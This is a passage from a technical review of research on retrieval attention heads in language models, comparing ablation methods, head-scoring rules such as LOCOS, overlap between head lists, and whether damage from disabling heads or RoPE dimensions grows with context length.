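| OLMo-2-7B | 87 of 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 of 784 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The study is a single-author preprint that nobody has independently replicated, although Bayram has released the code. He removed every head above his threshold rather than a set number of the strongest, and he points out that exact-match scoring makes an all-or-nothing result more likely. If a model still copied each character correctly 60 percent of the time after losing these heads, it would get a whole five-character code right only about 8 percent of the time. An accuracy of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model retrieved no information from the needle.

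Qwen's partial collapse may be due to more backup among its other heads. Alternatively, Bayram may have missed some of its retrieval heads, which could then have kept retrieving. His quick detection method, which checks where each head attends as the answer begins, agreed poorly with a stricter copying score in this model.

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, removed fewer heads and tested more ordinary tasks, in several languages. Two of these are MLQA, in which the model answers questions about a passage, and MGSM, which consists of school mathematics problems. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

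| Heads removed | MLQA (F1), retrieval heads | MLQA (F1), random heads | MGSM (% correct), retrieval heads | MGSM (% correct), random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 41.8 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| 15 | 40.7 | 43.2 | 58.7 | 54.2 |
| 25 | 37.0 | 42.8 | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 32.4 | 40.9 | 13.1 | 42.0 |

On MLQA, as in the earlier findings, removing more retrieval heads did increasing harm, while removing random heads did hardly any. On MGSM, removing 15 random heads did more harm than removing the 15 strongest retrieval heads. Much of that harm was in Swahili, where removing the random heads lowered accuracy from 48.0 to 28.4 percent and removing the retrieval heads changed nothing. When 25 or 50 heads were removed, removing retrieval heads clearly did more harm, but removing random heads still produced a substantial part of the loss.

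The mathematics scores also fell more steeply than the question-answering scores, although finding an answer in a passage looks more like a retrieval task. This may be because one wrongly copied number anywhere in a long chain of reasoning can spoil the result. But other heads may matter more than retrieval heads for such problems. Patel and colleagues identified a set of heads that attend to a word in one language while the model writes its translation in another. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.7 percent on MGSM when 25 of these heads were removed, compared with 38.9 percent when retrieval heads were removed.

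They also had a language model classify the errors Qwen2.5-7B made after losing 25 heads. They looked at questions that the intact model answered correctly but that it got wrong after losing either set. In the English part of MMLU-ProX, a harder multilingual exam, about 87 percent of the errors after removing retrieval heads were classified as retrieval failures and 10 percent as incoherent text. In Swahili, 84 percent were classified as incoherent. The judge's instructions defined a retrieval failure broadly, as fluent text with missing, incorrect or invented information, so the category probably includes some reasoning errors. The Swahili result still suggests that removing retrieval heads can make a model's text incoherent in a language it handles poorly.

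### What removing dozens of heads can prove

These experiments are good evidence that some of the removed heads are necessary for copying needles in the models tested, but not that all of them are. Bayram's 87 heads include all those above a threshold, and a small group of them might account for the whole collapse. The threshold is also arbitrary. Wu and colleagues set it at 0.1, Patel and colleagues at 0.01, and *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025), which tests whether models abandon correct answers, at 0.5. All three remove a fixed number of the strongest heads, which at least makes the ablations comparable.

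A random-head control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that losing any 50 heads would ruin the model. But the control is fairly weak, because many randomly chosen heads may be attending to the attention sink during a needle test, in which case they output almost nothing and removing them has little effect. A stronger control would remove heads that contribute as much to the answer as retrieval heads do but don't attend to the needle.

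Gema and colleagues ran such a control for their own method, which selects heads by how much they raise the score of the correct answer. Testing those heads by removing them could be circular, because removing heads that raise an answer's score is bound to make that answer less likely, whether or not they retrieve anything. The researchers therefore also removed heads that contributed strongly to the correct answer, but mostly from text outside the needle. Performance on NoLiMa stayed close to normal, as it did when they removed random heads. Removing the 50 top-ranked heads, which draw on the needle, brought performance close to zero in most models. The effect evidently depends on where heads get their information as well as how much they contribute.

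How experimenters disable a head can also affect the comparison. Bayram's method leaves the head with no output. Patel and colleagues instead replace all of its attention logits with the same very large negative number, and state that its attention weights then approach zero. But softmax turns equal logits into equal weights, so the procedure, taken literally, makes the head output an average over all the tokens it can attend to. The code of Wu and colleagues masks either the attention matrix or the query, and a query of zeros would have the same effect. In a long text, this average contains very little of the needle, so retrieval through that head fails either way. However, the average may add noise that removing the head would not, and this noise could cause some of the damage seen when random heads are disabled. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* describes a related risk, as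 thinned-out attention did worse on GLUE than attention removed altogether.

A small effect from removing heads is hard to interpret when the intact model already does badly on the task. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested Qwen and Gemma models on lists of records, with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the intact models found the next item on the list in 69 to 100 percent of cases, and removing the selected heads did more damage than removing random heads from the same layers, at least at the larger numbers of heads tested. Without reasoning, the intact models gave the right final answer only 13 to 29 percent of the time, and the difference between removing selected and random heads was weak and inconsistent. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that search through images. Removing the relevant heads had the clearest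 effect at haystack sizes of 2 to 20. The effect was smaller at larger sizes, where the intact model was already close to guessing between yes and no.

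## Do heads found with one needle test matter in another?

An ablation tests only the heads on the experimenter's list. Wu and colleagues listed heads that copy a planted sentence word for word, and removing them ruins the model's performance on the plain needle test. If removing the same heads doesn't hurt performance on a different test, the model may not need retrieval heads there, or it may rely on ones that aren't on the list. Researchers have since made lists by other methods, and these often share few heads with the original.

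### Scoring what a head writes

The retrieval score misses heads that read one thing and write another, as NoLiMa often requires. If the needle says that Yuki lives by the Eiffel Tower and the question asks which character has been to Paris, a head may read "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki". It can probably do this because earlier layers have passed information about Yuki to the later words of the sentence. Gema and colleagues found that the top head's average retrieval score fell from 0.97 on the plain needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

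Some of that fall may come from how the score is calculated. If it divides by the number of tokens in the needle, as in the original definition, a head that perfectly copied a one-token name from a twelve-token needle would score only 0.08.

Gema and colleagues therefore developed logit-contribution scoring (LOCOS), which measures how much a head's output favours the correct answer. A model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary. It scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final state of the residual stream. LOCOS applies the same operation to what one head writes. The contribution of each earlier token *j* is

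$$c_j = w_j \, (u \cdot o_j)$$

where *w* is the head's attention weight on that token, *o* is what the head would write if it attended to that token alone, and *u* is the vector of the answer token. In the paper's example, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30 percent of its attention but writes nothing that favours "Yuki", so its contribution is about zero. Another gives it only 8 percent and contributes 1.3. Ranking the heads by attention would put the wrong one first.

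A head might also favour "Yuki" wherever it reads, for instance because it favours names in general. LOCOS corrects for this by comparing the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of *n* tokens in a text of *T* tokens,

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{needle}} c_j \; - \; \frac{n}{T-n} \sum_{\text{rest}} c_j$$

The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score is 4.7 minus 0.23, or about 4.5. The head ranks high because the needle contributes far more per token, even though most of the head's support for "Yuki" comes from the rest of the text. The final score is an average over all the answer tokens in trials that the model got right.

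LOCOS has two limitations that matter for tests under load. It measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, so it can overlook a head whose output becomes useful after later layers process it. It may also underrate heads when the haystack contains distractors related to the answer, because the distractors increase the amount LOCOS subtracts.

### Removing the heads that LOCOS selects

Gema and colleagues tested their lists of heads on 800 NoLiMa trials they hadn't used to select the heads. They disabled a head by replacing its query with its average query over 50 trials, so its attention no longer depended on the question. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer appears in the reply in the right order.

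On NoLiMa, the intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401. Removing the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score to 0.000, while removing the top 50 literal-copying heads lowered it to 0.292. Removing random heads never lowered it below 0.358. With five LOCOS heads removed, the score was 0.321, but with five literal-copying heads removed, the score was 0.406. Someone who removed only those five literal-copying heads might have concluded that NoLiMa doesn't depend on retrieval heads.

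Computing the original retrieval score on NoLiMa itself did not help. Removing the top five heads ranked by this score raised the model's NoLiMa score to 0.428, and removing the top 50 lowered it only to 0.337. Using examples from the right task is evidently not enough if the scoring rule measures the wrong behaviour.

To find out how much it matters what a head writes, Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by attention alone, still comparing the needle with the rest of the text. Removing the top 50 heads in this ranking lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, so about half of LOCOS's advantage over literal copying on that model doesn't depend on measuring what heads write. On Qwen3-32B, removing the heads LOCOS chose lowered the score much further (to 0.077, compared with 0.346 for attention alone). The two methods were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

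Gemma-3-27B was an exception. Removing the top 20 LOCOS heads left a score of 0.369, while removing the top 20 by attention left only 0.118. Gema and colleagues suspected that LOCOS ranked heads poorly because it doesn't account for later layers, so they added a learned correction. The correction closed much of the gap when they removed many heads, but made the selection of the top few heads worse. They conclude that in this model, attention identifies the important heads better than any measure they tried of what heads write.

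To check against circularity, the researchers removed heads that favour the answer mainly from text outside the needle. They used the 50 lowest-ranked LOCOS heads, which all had negative scores in all six models. This control is useful but imperfect, because a head that draws on the whole text may favour "Yuki" and several other names equally, in which case removing it wouldn't change which name the model chooses.

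The random control is weaker because it doesn't match the heads by layer. In the three Qwen3 models, the heads with the highest LOCOS scores were all in the last quarter of the layers, where losing 50 heads might disrupt any answer. The best evidence against general disruption is that the models could still answer questions that don't require retrieval.

### What else fails without those heads

Gema and colleagues tested the same models on three kinds of question that don't depend on the context: which country a city is in, popular facts such as who somebody's mother was, and simple sums such as 47 plus 23. Accuracy stayed near normal after they removed the LOCOS heads. However, these questions seem to have come without a haystack, while the NoLiMa texts ran to thousands of tokens, so the comparison changes both the kind of task and the context length. Putting the same sums at the end of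 a 5,000-token text would separate the two effects.

Removing the LOCOS heads also lowered scores on the plain needle test of literal retrieval in five of the six models, though less steeply than on NoLiMa. The LOCOS heads apparently include some that the models use in both tests and others that they need only when they have to infer the answer.

Two further benchmarks tested whether the list transfers to tasks that were not used to select it. MuSiQue asks questions that depend on several facts. BABILong describes people carrying objects around a house, mixed with irrelevant narrative, and asks where an object is now. The text names many rooms, so the model has to work out which one the object was taken to last. Removing 50 LOCOS heads from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong.

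The transfer was less consistent in other models. Across the six models and two benchmarks, removing LOCOS heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight of twelve cases, but caused the largest drop of any method in only six. Removing random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in eleven of the twelve.

On MuSiQue, removing literal-copying heads hurt performance more than removing LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. But removing literal-copying heads from Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B slightly raised accuracy on BABILong, so in these two models those heads helped on only one of the two long-context tasks.

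Gema and colleagues tested NoLiMa at ten text lengths between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, but they report only results pooled across lengths, even in the appendices. Their study is strong evidence that the choice of heads matters, but it can't show whether LOCOS heads matter more as the text gets longer.

### Heads that link the question to the passage

Zhang and colleagues scored each head by the attention that runs from the question to the relevant passages, averaged over the question's tokens:

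$$\text{query-focused score} = \frac{1}{\text{question tokens}} \sum_{\text{question}} \text{attention to the relevant passages}$$

Zhang and colleagues scored heads by a form of evidence attention, the share of a head's attention that falls on the tokens holding the answer. They averaged this share over the question's tokens, so a head scores 0.20 if half of them give the relevant passages 30 percent of its attention and the other half give them 10 percent. They then averaged each head's scores over 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark built from long chat histories, and called the highest-scoring heads query-focused retrieval heads. The other passages are realistic distractors, so a head must distinguish the relevant passages from them to score well.

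In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 query-focused heads include only 8 of the top 32 literal-copying heads. Removing the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the plain needle test almost completely, while removing the 32 literal-copying heads did much less damage, even though they had been selected on this kind of test. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 16 query-focused heads also did clearly more damage than removing 16 literal-copying heads, but the difference was smaller when 32 were removed.

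A possible explanation is that the model has more spare heads for copying the needle than for finding it. If no head connects the question to the needle, the copying heads aren't directed to the right words, but once the model has located those words, several heads may be able to copy them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and say they can't fully explain why their heads work better.

They did separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the examples. They ranked passages by the heads' attention, without removing any heads, and measured the percentage of relevant passages in LongMemEval that reached the top of the ranking.

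| How they chose the heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying, plain needle test | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused score, plain needle test | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Query-focused score, LongMemEval questions | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Changing the scoring rule accounted for most of the improvement in Qwen and about half in Llama. Realistic examples helped both models a little more. This fits the NoLiMa result, where the original score selected the wrong heads even with examples from the right task.

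### How much the lists overlap

Other researchers have compared lists of heads selected for different purposes. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects heads for ranking passages by relevance. Patel and colleagues compared retrieval heads with the heads they had linked to translation. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, and compares the heads that copy needles with those the models use to transcribe pictures of text, tables and formulas.

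| Lists compared | Heads in common |
|---|---|
| Literal copying and query-focused, Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of the top 32, 32 of the top 64 |
| Literal copying and contrastive, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of the top 8 |
| Literal copying and contrastive, Mistral-7B | 2 of the top 8 |
| LOCOS and testing heads one at a time, Qwen3-8B | 2 of the top 10 |
| LOCOS and testing heads one at a time, Gemma-3-12B | 3 of the top 10 |
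| Retrieval and translation | 2 of the top 15, about half of the top 50 |
| Copying needles and transcribing images, Qwen3-VL | 13 to 15 of the top 20 |

To compare LOCOS with testing heads one at a time, Gema and colleagues ran the model with the needle removed or scrambled, inserted a single head's output from a normal run, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. The results agreed so little with LOCOS that they regard the heads on the LOCOS list as important collectively, and don't claim that each one is essential.

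Even the small overlaps are mostly well above chance. Two random lists of 32 heads from Llama's 1,024 would share about one head, and two random lists of 64 would share about four. Sampling error could explain some of the disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues found it to be fairly small. When they repeated their method on three separate samples of 128 questions, any two of the resulting lists shared 50 to 57 of their top 64 heads.

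The lists overlap more when the heads do the same job, even if the material looks very different. Transcribing a picture of a table is a form of copying and uses mostly the same heads as copying a needle. Patel and colleagues found that rankings of retrieval heads in different languages resemble each other much more than they resemble the ranking of translation heads. Induction heads also seem stable across materials. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that largely the same induction heads appear across datasets, while the heads that learn a particular task from examples vary substantially.

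Even two methods meant to find copying heads can disagree. Bayram compared his quick method with a stricter one, which supplies the correct answer and checks whether the answer's tokens attend back to the needle. Of all the heads on either list, 22 percent were on both in Qwen2.5-7B and 47 percent in OLMo-2-7B. In the table's terms, two lists of 50 heads would share about 18 for Qwen and 32 for OLMo.

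The choice between these methods can change the outcome of an experiment. In half of the heads on each list for Mistral-7B, Bayram zeroed the slowest-rotating components of the position encoding, which help to encode long distances. With the quick list, this lowered accuracy by only about 20 points compared with zeroing the fastest-rotating components. Zeroing the slow components in other heads from the same layers lowered accuracy to 58.5 percent, so the effect didn't seem specific to retrieval heads. With the stricter list, accuracy fell by 100 points, and the same change to other heads left it at 100 percent. Bayram ran this comparison only once, but it shows that a poor list can make a large effect look small.

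Different lists can still give similar results, though. In the same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the two lists shared only 14 percent of their heads, yet accuracy fell by 92.5 points with one and 100 with the other. Each list probably included enough of the important heads to cause a near-total failure.

### Other lengths and other versions of a model

The number of heads on a list also depends on the test length, the threshold and the random samples. Across his runs, Bayram's counts varied only slightly, from 81 to 95 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B and from 58 to 64 in Qwen2.5-7B. Extending the longest text from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens hardly changed them. But a stable count doesn't guarantee that the heads are the same. Numerical precision had little effect on the count or on which heads were found. When he repeated the search in OLMo with 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers, 86 of the 91 heads that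 appeared on either list were on both.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether heads found at one context length also work at another, again by using attention to rank passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads found in texts of 32,000 tokens retrieved 85.2 percent of the relevant LongMemEval passages at 128,000 tokens, while heads found at the longer length retrieved 85.6 percent. The gap was larger on a ranking task that combined encyclopedia questions with fact-checking, where the scores were 63.9 and 67.2 out of 100, respectively. Heads found in shorter texts therefore carry over well, but not perfectly. This is only indirect evidence about what ablation would show, since a head can be good at identifying the right passage without being necessary for the answer.

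Training can change how well the heads work. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, extended the context windows of two models from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training their attention heads on long texts. They compared real training examples with artificial ones, which ranged from rewritten documents to lists of random codes. The retrieval heads from artificial data overlapped strongly with those from real data, although the less useful datasets tended to produce fewer of them. The more closely the heads' scores resembled those from real data, the better the model did on the real task.

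Zhao and colleagues found that artificial data could train largely the same heads as real data but make them less effective. On a question-answering task with many documents, Llama-3-8B scored 0.83 after training on real data and at most 0.49 after training on artificial data. Replacing the outputs of the shared heads in a weaker model with those from a stronger one improved the weaker model's answers. The same list of heads can therefore give different ablation results in two versions of a model, because the heads contribute more in one than in the other.

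### What a null result is worth

If removing the listed heads has no effect, that is much weaker evidence than a collapse that doesn't occur when random heads are removed. The list may leave out the important heads, as it did when removing five literal-copying heads had no effect on NoLiMa. It may also include too few, so that the rest can still produce the answer. Or it may miss heads that matter only briefly, as Lin and colleagues found with fixed lists.

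A null result is more informative if removing the same heads from the same model damages another task of similar length and difficulty. The damage on MuSiQue shows that the ablation was strong enough to affect retrieval, so the lack of damage on BABILong is evidence that BABILong doesn't depend on literal-copying heads. It still seems to depend on some retrieval heads, since removing LOCOS heads lowered accuracy there in every model.

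A poor choice of which heads to remove can distort the measured interaction between load and head removal in either direction. An experimenter who finds heads in short texts and removes them in long ones may underestimate the damage in long texts, and so miss a real interaction. If the heads are found in long texts, the list may omit some that matter in short ones, and the experimenter could underestimate the damage there and find a false interaction. The same problem arises when one set of texts contains neutral filler and the other contains distractors. An experimenter can reduce the risk by finding heads separately under each load, combining the lists, and removing the combined set under both.

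## Does removing retrieval heads do more damage as the context grows?

Most ablation studies report one score averaged over many context lengths, so they can't show whether the damage grows with length. For example, Wu and colleagues removed 20 heads from Llama-2-7B-80K and reported a single score of 63.6 for needle tests of up to 100,000 tokens. That score could come from moderate damage at every length, or from almost no damage in short texts and near-total failure in long ones.

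Without its retrieval heads, OLMo-2-7B has an average accuracy of zero in Bayram's test, which covers texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy can't be negative, so it must have been zero at every length, including the shortest, which is about two pages. In this model, at least, retrieval heads matter even at 1,024 tokens. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less clear, because its average of 58 percent could reflect a decline from, for example, 90 percent at the shortest length to 25 percent at the longest.

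An ablation that brings accuracy to zero in a short text can't lower it further in a long one. To find out whether the damage grows with context length, an experimenter needs a weaker intervention that leaves the model partly working. One option is to disable only some of the dimensions in each head, which requires examining more closely how heads encode position.

### Fast and slow dimensions

In the models discussed here, a head's query and key usually have 128 dimensions each, which RoPE groups into 64 pairs. RoPE rotates each pair, like the hand of a clock, through an angle proportional to the token's position. The contribution of pair *i* to the dot product then depends on the distance *d* between the two tokens:

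$$\lVert q_i \rVert \, \lVert k_i \rVert \cos(\phi_i + d f_i), \qquad f_i = b^{-2i/128}$$

The first two factors are the sizes of the query and key in that pair, and *φ* is the angle between them before rotation. The frequency *f* is the angle, in radians, that the pair rotates per token. It falls from pair 0 to pair 63 at a rate set by the base *b*, which is 500,000 in OLMo-2.

The fastest pair turns one radian per token, or a full circle in about six tokens. If the query and key match perfectly in this pair, it raises the score of a token six places back and lowers the score of one three places back by about as much. In OLMo-2, the eight slowest pairs (16 dimensions) each turn less than 2.5 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so they contribute nearly the same amount wherever the needle is.

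Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, argue that heads can't rely on the dimensions RoPE rotates quickly to find distant information, because the distance varies from one text to the next and the rotation angle could be anything. To test this, they trained a single attention head to look up values by their keys, with and without RoPE. With RoPE, the head learned to give the fast dimensions little weight. Removing them hardly affected its performance, but removing the slow ones made it much worse. Without RoPE, the dimensions showed no such difference.

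This gives a reason to expect an interaction with distance. A pair that makes a full turn every 600 tokens turns only 30 degrees over 50 tokens, so it can still help to find a nearby word. Over 2,000 tokens it makes more than three full turns. As the target gets farther away, fewer pairs remain reliable, and the head depends more on the slowest ones.

### Near and distant answers

Chiang and Yogatama tested the idea on three language models. They gave each model a question with 20 documents and put the answer in the first, tenth or twentieth, the last being nearest to the question. They selected heads that directed a lot of attention from the question and answer back to the earlier text, and masked 16 dimensions in each. Masking the fastest dimensions slightly raised average accuracy in all three models. Masking the slowest had these effects:

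| Model | Dimensions masked | Answer in 1st document (%) | Answer in 10th (%) | Answer in 20th (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.5 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 slowest | 13.8 | 17.3 | 52.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 59.3 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16 slowest | 42.2 | 40.1 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 60.4 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 slowest | 19.6 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

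Llama lost 47 points when the answer was in the first document and none when it was in the last. OLMo showed the same pattern with smaller losses, but Qwen lost about 40 points at every position. So the loss clearly depended on how far back the answer was in two of the three models. Every prompt contained 20 documents, so the total length was roughly constant, and the result doesn't show what happens when only the length grows.

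Chiang and Yogatama did not mask the same dimensions in other heads, or an equal number of random dimensions, as a control, so part of the loss could be general damage. Their selection rule is also loose, because a head can attend heavily to the documents without attending to the right one.

### Zeroing more of each head

Bayram repeated the experiment with these controls and a needle test. He simultaneously zeroed the same dimensions in the 30 highest-scoring heads in OLMo-2-7B, about a third of its retrieval heads. Each text had 4,096 tokens, with the needle in the middle. The intact model answered all 200 questions correctly.

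| Dimensions zeroed in each head, out of 128 | Accuracy, slowest dimensions (%) | Accuracy, random dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 16 | 88.5 | 100 |
| 32 | 17.5 | 98 |
| 48 | 11.5 | 87 |
| 64 | 7.0 | 37.5 |

Zeroing the lowest-frequency quarter of the dimensions nearly destroyed retrieval, while zeroing a random quarter did almost nothing. A dimension's frequency mattered much more than the size of its weights. When Bayram zeroed the 16 dimensions with the largest query weights, accuracy stayed at 100 percent.

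Two further controls used the 16 slowest dimensions. Zeroing them in non-retrieval heads from the same layers left accuracy at 100 percent, so the loss depends on the choice of heads. Zeroing them in the retrieval heads raised perplexity on plain text only from 2.17 to 2.19. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens. The test passages were evidently quite predictable, so this control may understate the harm to the model's predictions on harder text.

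In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions of the top 30 heads did far more damage, leaving accuracy at 31 percent on average over three runs. The damage was also less specific. Accuracy fell to about 92 percent when Bayram changed the other heads, and changing the retrieval heads raised perplexity by about 10 percent. Some of these dimensions seem to help Qwen predict ordinary text as well as retrieve needles.

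Over 4,096 tokens, the slowest 16 dimensions barely rotate, so they carry very little information about a token's position, although Bayram describes the slow dimensions as encoding long-range position. They may instead be useful because they let a head match content almost regardless of position. If so, zeroing them removes part of the head's ability to match the needle's content, and the damage at 4,096 tokens doesn't by itself show that length or distance was the cause.

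### From 4,096 to 8,192 tokens

Bayram tested length directly by running Qwen2.5-7B on texts of 8,192 tokens, changing the same 30 heads as before. The intact model still answered every question correctly. Zeroing the slowest dimensions lowered accuracy by 78 points, compared with 72 points at 4,096 tokens. He concludes that the model's dependence on these dimensions "genuinely grows with context".

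A six-point gap is weak evidence for that conclusion. He ran the longer test with one random seed, the number that determines which samples the experiment draws. Even with 200 samples at each length, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. At 4,096 tokens, his three seeds gave losses of 65.5, 69.5 and 72 points, and the longer run matches the seed with the largest loss. His comparison of detection methods, which also removed about half of the model's retrieval heads at 4,096 tokens, gave a loss of 92.5 points with the quick list. The results at 4,096 tokens therefore differ from each other by more than the six points between the two lengths.

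Subtracting the loss from changing control heads makes the growth look larger. Changing those heads lowered the score by 10.5 points at 4,096 tokens and not at all at 8,192, so the loss specific to retrieval heads rose from 61.5 to about 78 points. But this correction may mostly add noise, because it would be odd for a longer text to make the model less sensitive to such changes, and the control loss at 4,096 tokens varied between seeds from 1.5 to 11 points.

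When the needle is in the middle of the text, doubling the text also doubles the needle's distance from the question. If the damage does grow with context length, the cause could be the distance effect that Chiang and Yogatama observed in Llama and OLMo but not in Qwen.

### How many heads the experiment covers

The measured damage depends heavily on the share of retrieval heads that the experimenter changes. Bayram varied this share in two other models, zeroing one eighth of the dimensions in each head. The losses here are relative to zeroing the same number of the fastest dimensions:

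| Model | Heads changed | Share of detected retrieval heads (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51 | 50 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 101 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 31 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 62 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 100 | 69.0 |

With 30 heads, the results are close to null, so an experiment that stopped there might have suggested that these models don't need the slow dimensions. All the results come from a single seed, and the Mistral heads come from the quick detection method, which worked poorly in that model. But the increase from 4.5 to 97.5 points in Qwen2.5-14B is far too large to be sampling error.

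The same list of retrieval heads can cover a different share of the working heads in a short text than in a long one, which complicates comparisons between lengths. *HydraHead* (2026) maps the 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B and identifies some that become more important as the context grows and others that become less so. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that heads selected on long texts have a small advantage at that length.

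The chance of detecting a difference between context lengths also depends on the strength of the intervention. In OLMo at 4,096 tokens, zeroing 8 dimensions had almost no effect, while zeroing 48 lowered accuracy nearly as far as it could fall. Zeroing an intermediate number would give the best chance, because a small change in difficulty can then noticeably change the score.

### How constant damage can look like a long-context effect

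Bayram first tested the 30 strongest heads in OLMo-2 one at a time, zeroing 16 dimensions in each and running the needle test at 4,096 tokens. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent whichever dimensions he chose, but zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions in all 30 heads together lowered it by 11.5 points. He attributes the unchanged accuracy in the single-head tests to a ceiling effect, in which one head had too little influence to overcome the model's margin.

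As *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026) points out, the effects of removing heads separately need not add up to the effect of removing them together.

A single attention head matters more when a model has few of them. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B that keeps only the 20 attention heads most important for retrieval and replaces the other 492 with state-space components. For 11 of the 20, removing that head alone lowered accuracy on a lookup task below 70 percent.

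Length can affect the margin in a similar way, and a simple model shows the consequences. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers correctly, and let the answer margin *m* be the natural logarithm of the odds, *p* divided by 1 − *p*. Accuracy is then the logistic function of the margin:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Suppose ablation subtracts 3 from the margin at any context length. The intact model has a margin of 8 in a short text and 3 in a long one, because the long text is harder.

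| Measure | Short text, intact | Short text, ablated | Long text, intact | Long text, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer margin | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Accuracy (%) | 99.97 | 99.3 | 95.3 | 50.0 |
| Log-probability of the answer | −0.0003 | −0.007 | −0.049 | −0.693 |

Ablation lowers accuracy by less than one point in the short text and by 45 points in the long one. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would report that the heads matter mainly in long contexts, even though removing them lowered the margin by the same amount at both lengths. In a still longer text, where the intact margin was −2, accuracy would fall only from 12 percent to 0.7 percent, so the apparent damage would rise with length and then shrink.

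### What log-probabilities add

A model can predict a word with high accuracy while giving it only a moderate probability. Huang gave GPT-2 small four words followed by the first three again, and the model predicted the fourth word correctly 99.5 percent of the time. Its average log-probability for that word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of only about 44 percent, but each alternative was nearly always less likely.

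Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the correct word's log-probability by 0.41 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 44 to 29 percent. The correct word could often still rank first after such a fall, leaving accuracy unchanged. GPT-2 got none of Huang's addition problems right, so any further decline there could appear in its average log-probability of −7.44 but not in its accuracy.

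But log-probability also has a ceiling, because it can't rise above zero. In the worked example, it falls by 0.006 in the short text and 0.64 in the long one, so by this measure ablation still seems to do more harm in the long text. Only the answer margin falls by the same amount in both. When a model is almost certain of the answer, experimenters should also compare the right answer with the alternatives, for instance by subtracting the log-probability of the best wrong answer. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports changes in both log-probability and accuracy at 32,000 tokens, but many ablation studies report only accuracy.

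The logistic model can also be used to roughly check published results. In Bayram's test of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy after the intervention was 28 percent at 4,096 tokens (a margin of −0.94) and about 22 percent at 8,192 (a margin of −1.28). If doubling the text lowered the intact model's margin by 0.34, then the intervention lowered the margin by the same amount at both lengths. A decline that small would not show up in the accuracy of an intact model that answers every question correctly.

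Chiang and Yogatama's result holds up better. In Llama, masking lowered the margin by about 2.3 when the answer was in the first document and slightly raised it when the answer was in the last. In OLMo, the margin fell by about 0.7 with the answer in the first document and by less than 0.1 with it in the last. The intact models had similar accuracy at all three positions, well away from 0 and 100 percent, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the difference. This calculation treats all the questions as equally hard, which they surely weren't, but only an unusual mix of easy and hard questions would produce a gap as large as Llama's.

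### Single heads at two lengths

A model that struggles with long texts makes it possible to test heads individually. *SEAL* (Lee, Seok and colleagues, 2025) used LongChat-7B, which accepts up to 32,000 tokens. The model had to find the number on a named line among many similar lines, and its accuracy fell from 98 percent at 9,000 tokens to 32 percent at 31,000.

Lee and colleagues removed one head at a time and measured the change in accuracy at a medium and a long context length. The changes reached about 20 points or more in either direction, so removing some heads improved retrieval. Heads that helped or hurt retrieval at one length tended to do the same at the other. This is evidence that the model uses largely the same heads at both lengths. It is weaker evidence on whether their contribution grows, because the intact model's accuracy differs between the two lengths.

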